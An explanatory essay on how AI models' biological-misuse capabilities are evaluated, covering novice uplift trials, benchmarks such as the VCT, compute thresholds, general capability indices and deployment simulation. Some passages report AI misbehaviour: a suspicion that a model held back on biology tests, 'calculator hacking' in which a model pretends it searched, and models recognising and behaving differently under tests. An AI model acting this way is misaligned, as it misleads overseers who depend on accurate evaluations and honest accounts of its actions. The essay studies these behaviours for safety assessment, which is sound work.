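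The study also provided a rare check on expert judgement about bottlenecks. The researchers expected novices to find growing cells difficult because it requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether cells look healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded. Two other tasks, assembling DNA and producing the virus, were much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. Even 300 excellent questions about growing cells would therefore have tested a step that was not the main bottleneck.

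Zhang and colleagues studied novices working at computers, and their results look very different. They recruited 57 people, 47 with a science or engineering background and ten without, and gave them problems from eight collections of biology tasks. The ten without one alternated between working with and without language models, while the others did their task in only one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

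The study's headline figure, a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. Reading it as a ratio of scores exaggerates the gain. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better on the molecular biology test, where they scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

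The comparison is a bit unfair to the experts, who had at most half an hour for each question and no access to a model. An expert with a model and several hours might do far better than either group. The novices also did worse on many tests than the models did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% without human help, almost twice the score of novices using models. Some novices evidently got a good answer from a model but submitted a different one.

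About 90% of participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards barely hinder misuse, but it seems like weak evidence to me because the VCT's rules exclude explicitly hazardous material, which gives a model fewer reasons to refuse.

### How both trials can be right

Both trials used models of about the same age, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models don't explain the difference. The participants used the models for different tasks.

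In the computer trial, an expert had already done part of the work by writing the question. A VCT question describes the experiment, gives the relevant details and uses the right technical terms, so a novice can give it to a model and copy out the answer. In the laboratory, a novice with a dish of dying cells doesn't know which details matter. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. In the DNA task, models frequently recommended incorrect sequences and materials. People with models placed their first order for materials sooner than the internet group, but were about as likely to order the right ones.

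Some knowledge may also be hard to convey in text. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Participants who used models more did not do better at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have changed the results much.

A large gain from a very low base can also leave most people failing. Novices with models still got nearly three quarters of the VCT questions wrong. Anyone whose project depended on several right answers in a row would probably still get stuck, even though their chances had improved greatly in relative terms. This, together with the laboratory trial's low sensitivity, makes the two sets of results reasonably consistent. Mid-2025 models were good at supplying knowledge to novices, who were bad at turning it into finished laboratory work.

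The implications for the models of late 2026 are less clear. The best VCT score has risen by about 17 percentage points since spring 2025, but nobody knows how large an increase corresponds to one more novice finishing the laboratory work. The two trials can't establish this relationship, because they tested different people on different tasks and used only one generation of models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

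Some evidence comes from newer models, but it addresses other parts of the problem. Anthropic's work with Mythos 5.2 involved teams of experts, so it reveals little about novices. Reviewers at SecureBio judged, without a comparison group, that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

Laboratory trials will always lag behind model releases. During the eight weeks of the 2025 trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the results came out six months after the last session. Ho and Berg suggest running such studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release. This seems sensible, because repeating the same tasks in the same laboratory with new models could at least show whether gains on question sets were starting to carry over to laboratory work.

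### Harder questions

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one can make it a worse measure of the threat. SecureBio's World-Class Biology covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it in mid-2026, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which had come out only a few months earlier. Scores can still rise somewhat, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower than its predecessor. But rare knowledge isn't necessarily dangerous, and someone trying to make a known virus may never need it.

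SecureBio also updated the VCT to make it more resistant to shortcuts, such as picking up clues from the wording. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which suggests that shortcuts were not responsible for much of the model's score on the original. The equal scores also mean that the new version leaves testers no more room to measure improvement than the old one did.

Comparisons with human experts are also becoming less informative. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 exceeded all expert scores on its knowledge tests, as did GPT-5.6 Sol. Expert scores give people some idea of what a model's score means, for example when the model scores 30% and experts score 22%. Once a model outscores every expert who took the test, a further five points could mean better laboratory advice or better recall of obscure facts. The answer key also becomes harder to check,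 because the model has outscored the people who would check it.

### Unpublished results

OpenAI's Bio-Probe tests models on unpublished experiments, whose results they can't have memorised. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by Turner, OpenAI collected 21 private results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported the hypothesis.

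For now, OpenAI's use of academics' unpublished results prevents models from relying on memorised answers. Once the academics publish, later models may learn the results in training, and OpenAI will need new ones. Unpublished results are scarce because researchers have to share work they haven't yet announced.

Twenty-one results are also too few to distinguish between models of similar ability. If a model predicted 15 of them correctly, or 71%, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 86%, which is consistent with both random guessing and high accuracy. The true uncertainty could be greater, because each academic supplied about three results on average, and results from the same laboratory may be easy or hard to predict for the same reason.

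A model that scores high on Bio-Probe by predicting experiments well could save researchers from testing bad ideas, and it could presumably do the same for someone developing a weapon. But this would matter most to skilled groups attempting something new, because a novice following a known procedure has few hypotheses to choose between. OpenAI calls Bio-Probe exploratory, which seems right, as nobody has yet shown that choosing hypotheses is a bottleneck for an attacker.

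### Longer tasks

Other tests use practical tasks instead of questions. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models software tools and set them tasks such as writing code for a laboratory robot. A program checks the finished work, so grading doesn't rely on human judgement. For comparison, biologists with programming experience also attempted the tasks, with up to five hours for each, and spent 175 hours in total.

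The agents beat the median expert on every task. On the robot task, experts averaged 20%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores in all ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on a DNA design task where experts averaged 33%. So agents had already reached the maximum score on parts of the benchmark by the time it was published. The human baselines are also rough. Only nine people attempted the robot task, and some of their errors were in programming, so the comparison may measure coding skill as much as biology skill.

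Liu and colleagues checked the result in a laboratory, which designers of question sets rarely do. They had an older model, o4-mini-high, write instructions for a real robot while a person supplied photographs and pasted in any error messages. All three attempts assembled the DNA. The model did better with the real robot than in simulation, probably because someone kept showing it its errors until the code ran. In simulation, it could check its own work but often didn't do so thoroughly.

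Scores from agents working alone can understate what an agent and a patient person could do together, and so can tests that allow only one answer. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) scores the riskiness of models' answers to biological design problems. The pooled score was 0.359 when models answered once without tools, and 0.475 when they had tools and several rounds to revise their answers. Models with lower initial scores tended to gain more, so a ranking based on single answers could be misleading. Two models scored slightly lower with the extra help, so it is worth testing both ways.

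Even so, most biology tasks are short compared with real research. *BixBench3* (2026) points out that software engineers already have a benchmark with tasks that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, while biology tests mostly consist of questions or isolated analyses. BixBench3 is one of several newer benchmarks with tasks the size of a research study, but according to *OmicsBench* (2026), these usually give the agent the whole task in a single request. A scientist would look at the first result before deciding what to do next, and might correct the agent. OmicsBench also criticises sorting failures into categories chosen beforehand, because this hides failures of a kind the designers did not expect.

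Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory comes closest to testing a complete project. OpenAI, as quoted by Turner, says the task would take several weeks in a real laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate simulated instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. The simulation addresses the weakest premise behind the VCT, that failure at troubleshooting prevents harm.

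But a simulated laboratory contains only the problems that its programmers included. Real samples get contaminated and real machines jam in ways the programmers may have left out, so a model could do better in a simulated laboratory than in a real one. The robot experiment shows that a model can also do worse in simulation. It is hard to know which error is larger until Sequitur or someone else repeats part of the task with real equipment.

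Since OpenAI hasn't yet set a threshold for concern, the first score can't show whether the model is a concern, but it can serve as a baseline for the next model. If OpenAI waits for several more models before choosing a threshold, it will be tempted to set one just above the latest score.

### Reporting what a test can show

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with comments from 23 experts, would make that temptation easier to spot. Developers who follow it report which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. Its 28 criteria also cover topics such as the number of questions, the effort made to get the model's best performance, and how the testers recruited their human experts. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it.

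Small details of how a test is run can change what a score means. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection used only the 107 of 279 VCT questions that don't need images. Experts scored 21.1% on that subset, close to their score on the full test, but a model that is bad at reading images could score much higher on the subset. Because Reflection disclosed the omission, readers know not to compare Beam's score with GPT-6.2 Astra's 61%.

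STREAM also asks developers to say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and to predict how models will perform in the near future. Both would help someone using an old assessment. If a developer wrote in 2025 that its reassuring conclusion depended on models scoring below the expert average, a reader in 2026 could see that the conclusion no longer held.

The standard covers only the reporting of question sets and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology, and McCaslin and colleagues say that it doesn't assess a test's quality. A developer could fully meet it by clearly describing a test that every model passes. Developers may also withhold dangerous details from the public if an independent body sees them and vouches for the result. This exception is reasonable, but the details most likely to be dangerous are the ones that explain why a task is a bottleneck, so outsiders will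 often have to trust that it is one.

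## General capability measures as a substitute for specific tests

Specific tests are slow to write and cover only the threats their designers thought of. General capability measures are meant to summarize a model's overall ability in a single number. If models that are better at mathematics, coding and reasoning are usually better at biology too, an assessor could use that number to estimate a new model's biological ability without giving it a biology test.

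General capability measures have some advantages over specific tests. Developers publish general benchmark scores for most new language models, partly because high scores attract customers, while far fewer models are tested on virology. General measures also don't require anyone to anticipate the right threat or write questions that might themselves be dangerous. Developers know one such measure, the computing power used in training, roughly before they start training the model.

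### Training compute as a legal trigger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and a developer can work it out from the number of chips and how long they ran. Lawmakers have therefore used it to decide which developers have extra duties.

Under the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, so regulators can learn of a model before it exists. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including any later training of the same model. The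 2023 US executive order, since revoked, also used 10²⁶ for general models but set a much lower threshold of 10²³ for models of biological sequences.

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same abilities with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed to reach a given ability level falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ next year and 2.8 × 10²³ the year after. A model could then have the abilities that worried lawmakers with less than 3% of the compute they specified.

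The estimate is very rough. It depends on how much extra compute improves a model when nothing else changes, which Ho and colleagues could measure in only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Their results ranged from no decline to a fiftyfold decline per year. A fixed compute threshold would barely go out of date at the low end of that range, but would be obsolete within months at the high end. They also left out distilled models, which learn partly from the output of a larger model. Compute is an even worse guide to these models' capabilities, because the smaller model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one.

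### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

An index of benchmark results avoids this problem because it measures what models can do, regardless of how efficiently their developers trained them. But it has to account for models taking different tests. There is little point in giving a current model an easy test from 2019, or a 2019 model a research-level mathematics exam. Averaging the available scores would give an advantage to models that took easy tests.

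Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on one scale even if they have no test in common. In the method that Ho and colleagues developed for it, each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula for the predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A much more capable model should score close to 100%, and a much less capable one close to 0%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. It is shallow if a benchmark mixes very easy questions with very hard ones.

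In an invented example, an easy test has a difficulty of 1, a hard test has a difficulty of 2.5, and both have a slope of 2. Model A scores 73% on the easy test, which corresponds to a capability of 1.5. Model B scores 27% on the hard test, which corresponds to a capability of 2, so B is more capable despite its lower score. The formula predicts that A, which never took the hard test, would score about 12% on it.

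The researchers can estimate the difficulties because some models took both tests. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Only the gap between capability and difficulty affects the prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the researchers set it at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

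The public index uses different units, in which leading models score in the 160s. Epoch has also changed how it fits the scale. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new approach gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. This helps an assessor judge whether a two-point lead could be noise.

### Do biological abilities rise with the others?

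An assessor who uses a general capability index in place of a biology test assumes that models' abilities rise together, that the biological skills that matter for misuse rise with them, and that this relationship will hold for the next model, which nobody has tested.

There is good evidence that AI models' abilities rise together. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared many publicly available models and found that a few underlying dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation in their benchmark scores. They could use those dimensions to predict how well models would do on more complex tasks.

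Ho and colleagues later found much the same using a single index of general capability. Their predictions accounted for, on average, about 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures somewhat overstate the index's accuracy, because the researchers had fitted it to the same scores. A better test is how well the index predicts the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. It accounted for 85% of the variation in that length (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the typical individual benchmark.

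However, different abilities don't improve at exactly the same rate. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, also of Epoch, which found a second pattern that he called "Claudiness", a tendency to be strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. More recently, Epoch's Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, three points behind Fable. The gap between Astra's two scores is three times its overall lead, so an assessor can't reliably use the overall score to judge which model is better in a particular field.

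The evidence that ability in biology rises with general ability, as other abilities do, is weaker. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether benchmarks that researchers describe as measuring safety really measure something separate from general ability. They found that scores on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, rise closely with general ability. This makes WMDP less useful as a separate measure of safety, but it supports the idea that a general index could replace it. However, WMDP is so much like a science quiz that generally capable models would be expected to do well on it, so the correlation is little evidence of whether they are good at helping someone in a laboratory.

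Protein design is a more demanding case, because general language models learn mainly from text and specialised tools used to be far ahead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that in 30 design challenges, 43.7% of the designs from an unreleased internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised tool. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion.

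Each generation of OpenAI's general models has also become better at predicting the shape of a whole protein. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* reports average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.16 for GPT-5.6, 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for the internal model. This fits the premise, but all the results come from OpenAI's own preprint, which has not yet been peer-reviewed. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed what biological data it used in training, so it is hard to tell whether the models improved because they became better at reasoning in general or because they were trained on more biology.

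That uncertainty matters most for the premise about the next model. A developer can deliberately break the link between general capability and skill at biology by training a model on extra biology or by removing biology from its training data. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for the life sciences, in April 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Such a model could easily be better at biology than a general index would suggest. An assessor who knows about the extra training can allow for it, but developers often keep their training data secret.

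### What a correlation is worth

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, with 0 meaning no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even when a correlation sounds high, predictions of one quantity from the other can be far off.

Suppose models' scores on a biology test have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of ten points, and assessors have decided that a score of 70% would be dangerous. A new model hasn't taken the test, but assessors predict from its general index that it would score 60%, one standard deviation below the threshold. How likely is the model to score above 70%?

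The answer depends on the typical size of the prediction error, which is √(1 − r²) standard deviations for a correlation of r. For a correlation of 0.9, this is √0.19, or about 0.44, which is 4.4 points on this test. The model would have to beat its prediction by ten points, or about 2.3 times the typical error. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of this is about 1%. For a correlation of 0.7, the typical error is √0.51, or about 0.71, which is 7.1 points. Ten points is then only 1.4 times the typical error, and the chance rises to about 8%.

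If ten models had the same prediction, each with an 8% chance of being above the threshold, and their prediction errors were independent, there would be a 57% chance that at least one was above it. That chance would be about 10% if the correlation between the general measure and the specific test were 0.9. With a correlation of 0.7, an assessor would need a prediction about 17 points below the threshold, instead of ten, to reduce the chance for a single model to 1%.

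Ho and colleagues could account for 81% of the variation on their best-covered benchmarks, which is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.9. A figure of 71% is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.84, which would make the chance about 3%. But these figures are averages over all kinds of benchmark, and the ones in their collection lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The figure for practical virology might be higher or lower.

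A high correlation can also be misleading when it is calculated across a wide range of models. Models from 2019 to 2026 include some that are bad at everything and others that are good at almost everything, which guarantees a high correlation. But assessors usually want to know whether this month's model is more dangerous than last month's, and the two may have very similar general ability. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across all models, but the standard deviation of general ability is only a quarter as large among recent ones. If the errors stay the same size, the correlation among recent models is only about 0.46. The index would still show that they are all far better at biology than GPT-2, but it would be a poor guide to which of them is best at biology.

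The calculation also treats the next model as a random draw from the same population as earlier ones. If its developer has trained it on a large new collection of laboratory records, neither the 1% nor the 8% applies.

### Small models that know only biology

General capability measures work worst for biological AI tools. AlphaFold 2's training compute was well below even the US threshold for biological models, and less than a three-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

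Some biological models are much larger. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each unit of training data. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion base pairs, so its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. This is well above the US threshold but only a fifth of the EU's, which applies only to general-purpose models. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect bacteria. According to the newspaper, the ability of general AI grows predictably with compute, but in biology a relatively lightweight model trained on the right data can do this kind of work.

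Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, gave an early explanation of why language models and biological design tools need different treatment. Few companies can afford to train a leading language model, whereas some biological design tools are small and built for one problem, such as improving the harmless viruses that deliver gene therapy. Sandbrink expected language models mainly to make existing capabilities available to more people, and design tools mainly to extend what experts could do. If he was right, compute triggers cover the developers whose models widen access but miss many of those whose tools make experts more capable.

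Lowering the compute threshold would catch more of the small tools, but also many harmless models, because a model of virus proteins can take as much compute to train as a model of the weather. The 2023 US order tried to solve this with a separate threshold for models trained on biological data. That was sensible, but it required someone to identify biology as the danger first, which gives up part of the advantage of a general measure.

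A model that produces only protein sequences has no score on the Epoch benchmark index because it can't answer questions about mathematics or write software. It may still be far more capable in its own field than the best general models. On the test of protein shape where OpenAI's internal model averaged 0.38, the specialised tool ESMFold2 averaged 0.93, according to HeadTopics.

The index can also underestimate a general model that has access to such tools. In one of OpenAI's laboratory experiments, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, a specialised model proposed the sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which ones to make. OpenAI's partner then tested 322 proteins, and 35 attached to their targets, Infobae reports. GPT-6.2's general score reflects its own contribution to that result but not what the other models added.

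### GPT-6.2 Astra and the mixed results of 2026

The index should work better for GPT-6.2 Astra, since it is a general model. OpenAI promoted it as better than its predecessor at demanding tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch's Kelly Hong (2026) says that two of the models she tested top the index, and thezvi says that Epoch found Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra about equal. So GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, and an assessor using the index would have predicted that GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at biology.

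The biology tests didn't consistently support this. SecureBio found that the model improved slightly on the VCT and modestly on questions about human pathogens, but scored lower in molecular biology and on World-Class Biology. On a test of whether an agent could get around the screening of DNA orders, a version without safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% scored by the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own testing, according to thezvi, scores fell slightly on the tests for its High level of biological capability and rose slightly on those for Critical.

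The index would have worked better a few months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every previously tested model on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. This pattern fits a real but imperfect correlation. Large improvements in general ability usually bring improvements in biology, but a small gain on the index may not.

An assessor who relied on the index would have overestimated GPT-6.2 Astra's biological knowledge, which is safer than underestimating it. But the index could underestimate the next model's knowledge if that model improved little overall and a lot in virology.

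It is also possible that the index was right and the biology tests were wrong. The large improvements that Sequitur Research found in its simulated laboratory support this, because planning a long project and recovering from mistakes are general skills, which a general measure may track better than virology questions do. And if the model held back on the biology tests, as thezvi suspects, a test with no obvious connection to weapons might have measured its ability more accurately. The invited experts judged the model weak at thinking up new threats, but according to Turner's extract from the system card, OpenAI was piloting that exercise with two experts, who used deliberately minimal and open-ended prompts. The exercise can't show whether the model was better or worse than GPT-6 Astra, or what more skilful prompting would have produced.

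### Deciding when to test

Defenders of general measures can accept most of these problems and reply that assessors should use the measures to decide when to run biology tests, and use the tests to decide whether a model is safe. Mistakes in the general measures would then do much less harm. A false alarm would lead to an unnecessary round of testing. A measure with an 8% chance of missing a dangerous model is far too unreliable for a safety verdict, but it can help an evaluator who has time to examine only three of ten models choose which ones to test.

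Compute thresholds in law already work mostly as screening rules. A developer whose model crosses the EU's threshold has to evaluate the model but may still release it. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. These exceptions are reasonable for a screening rule, but would make little sense if compute were a direct measure of danger.

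Training compute and benchmark indices are useful at different times. A planned training run much larger than the last one gives evaluators months of warning, in which they can recruit experts and write new questions. Once the model exists, its benchmark scores show whether the extra compute made it more capable. Ho and colleagues only placed a model on their scale if it had scores on at least four benchmarks, so their index comes too late for early planning. But a developer can run general benchmarks privately within days, well before a laboratory study could finish.

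Evaluators could also use the index to detect when progress suddenly speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. The method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the rate had not changed. That error rate is far too high to justify banning a model, but it may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to extra tests. The delay is a bigger problem, since developers could release several models in three months.

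A high index score can't show that a model is dangerous either. Hong and her colleagues at Epoch gave six models real tasks from their own work, and none of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Someone trying to produce a weapon would need a model that can do the actual job, so a high score is a reason to test whether the model can.

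Biological tools need a different trigger for testing, such as their function, because they may use little compute and have no index score. General models with extra training in biology also need a different trigger. If developers had to disclose this training, evaluators could test those models regardless of their general scores.

Even with a good screening rule, evaluators who never test models below the trigger won't learn when the rule misses a dangerous one. They could test a few of those models at random each year. The results would also show how strongly general and biological ability are correlated, especially among models of similar strength. Part of that work needs no new tests, because SecureBio publishes a dashboard of biology scores, Epoch AI publishes its index, and some models appear in both.

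## Looking for dangerous capabilities nobody has named

Even with a virology test and an index of general capability, an assessor could miss a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test. Finding one requires open-ended evaluation, which means exploring a model without a fixed list of harms.

Ordinary red-teamers look for known kinds of failure. For example, they might try a hundred ways of getting a model to explain how to make a particular poison, and they know in advance what success would look like. An open-ended evaluator might instead give the model a hundred unrelated tasks and look for surprisingly good results. To find a dangerous capability this way, the evaluator has to choose a task that reveals it, and then somebody has to notice that the result could be dangerous. A chemist who saw a model design an unusual enzyme might be impressed without noticing the danger.

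### Having one model question another

People test a new model with riddles, trick questions and bits of their own work to find out what it can do. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) automates this process by having one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both roles.

In each round, the scientist receives a random sample of the tasks collected so far and proposes a new family of tasks, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks the proposal for errors and adjusts the difficulty to the subject's performance. It then compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and keeps it only if it is new in an interesting way. The subject attempts the tasks several times. Consistent success counts as a discovered capability, and consistent failure as a discovered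 weakness.

The researchers ran 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, as both scientist and subject. This produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid and mostly agreed with the automatic scoring.

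However, the scoring was a little too generous, and it matched human judgments least on very difficult tasks. This is a serious weakness in a search for dangerous abilities, which would probably involve difficult tasks. Even one of the successes that Lu and colleagues displayed is doubtful. GPT-4o described an object as a pyramid three units high with a total height of five units, which makes sense only if the pyramid stands on a block that GPT-4o did not describe.

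The results also depend on which model is the scientist. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that role, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. Many of the tasks were stranger than GPT-4o's, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echo. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several models as scientists. A model trained to avoid dangerous subjects may also propose few tasks about them, so a search for biological hazards would probably need a scientist without that training.

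Evaluators can reuse the tasks as ordinary tests. Lu and colleagues gave all 1,330 to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, to see where it fell short. When they ran a new search adapted to Llama, they found 1,395 tasks, including a logic puzzle that sent it into an endless loop. It therefore seems better to repeat the search for each new model than to rely on the previous model's list. The method so far covers only text tasks that the model answers in a single response, so it would miss an ability that appears only over a long project. They recommend adding it to existing safety tests rather than replacing them.

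### Replaying real conversations

A popular model's users try far more things than any team of testers could. OpenAI uses this in a method called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, while a language model counts the known kinds. After release, the researchers can repeat the count on real conversations to see how accurate the simulation was.

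They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tools or producing forbidden sexual content. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates of misbehaviour, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For misbehaviour that really occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the real rate of misbehaviour had changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall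 in 12 cases, and the prompts did so in seven.

However, a much simpler forecast, that each kind of misbehaviour would be exactly as common as in the previous model, did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than the simpler forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but was no more accurate on average. It did better in the 11 categories where the rate had changed at least 1.5-fold, coming closer in eight. Those categories matter most, but a developer can't know before release which ones they will be.

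The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues blame this mainly on differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

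Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find something nobody has named. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues show that auditing simulated conversations would have found it before release. They did the analysis afterwards, when they already knew about the behaviour, although OpenAI's summary suggests otherwise when it says at one point that the method "was able to surface" the behaviour before release. They describe the result as limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

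The simulation had a clearer advantage in hiding that it was a test, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. When GPT-5.2 classified conversations as real use or tests, it labelled as tests 5.1% of the simulated ones, 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the harm that the researchers are trying to predict. They therefore had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier tool responses, a judging model mistook the imitation for the real thing 49.5% of the time, about as often as if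 guessing. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI later ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts still identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

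Deployment simulation is much less suited to finding dangerous abilities in biology. It measures how a model responds to ordinary users, few of whom ask about anything that could help with a weapon. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model answered a billion messages a day, behaviour at that rate would still occur 5,000 times.

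The sample also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business customers, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone planning an attack would have good reasons to be in one of those groups. Old conversations also contain only what people asked of an older model. Few users will ask a model to run a laboratory until they think it can, so replaying their requests won't reveal that a new model is able to. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how well the method would cope with such a sudden change.

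### Testing for creativity in biology

EUREKA-Bench, OpenAI's test of inventiveness in computational biology, lets a developer measure a model's creativity on harmless problems without having to guess which biological threats that creativity might lead to. According to Turner's extracts from the GPT-6.2 system card, the problems include predicting what enzymes do, how stable proteins are, how genes are regulated, and how bacteria interact with the viruses that infect them.

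The accuracy score measures how well the model's method predicts results that OpenAI has held back, and the novelty score measures how original the method is. Evaluators need both, because a model could use a standard method that is accurate or invent one that doesn't work. Averaging the scores would give a model with 90 for accuracy and 10 for novelty the same result as one with 50 for each, though only the second has shown much sign of useful creativity. Novelty is harder to grade, because the grader must know what other researchers have tried and decide whether an unusual combination of familiar techniques counts as new.

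OpenAI sets the problems in EUREKA-Bench but lets the model find its own methods for solving them. Coming up with a new threat also requires thinking of the problem. OpenAI tested this more directly in the pilot exercise with two experts in pandemic science. They explored a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, using short prompts that imitated someone without specialist knowledge looking for dangerous ideas. They judged the model weak at combining known biological concepts into new threats.

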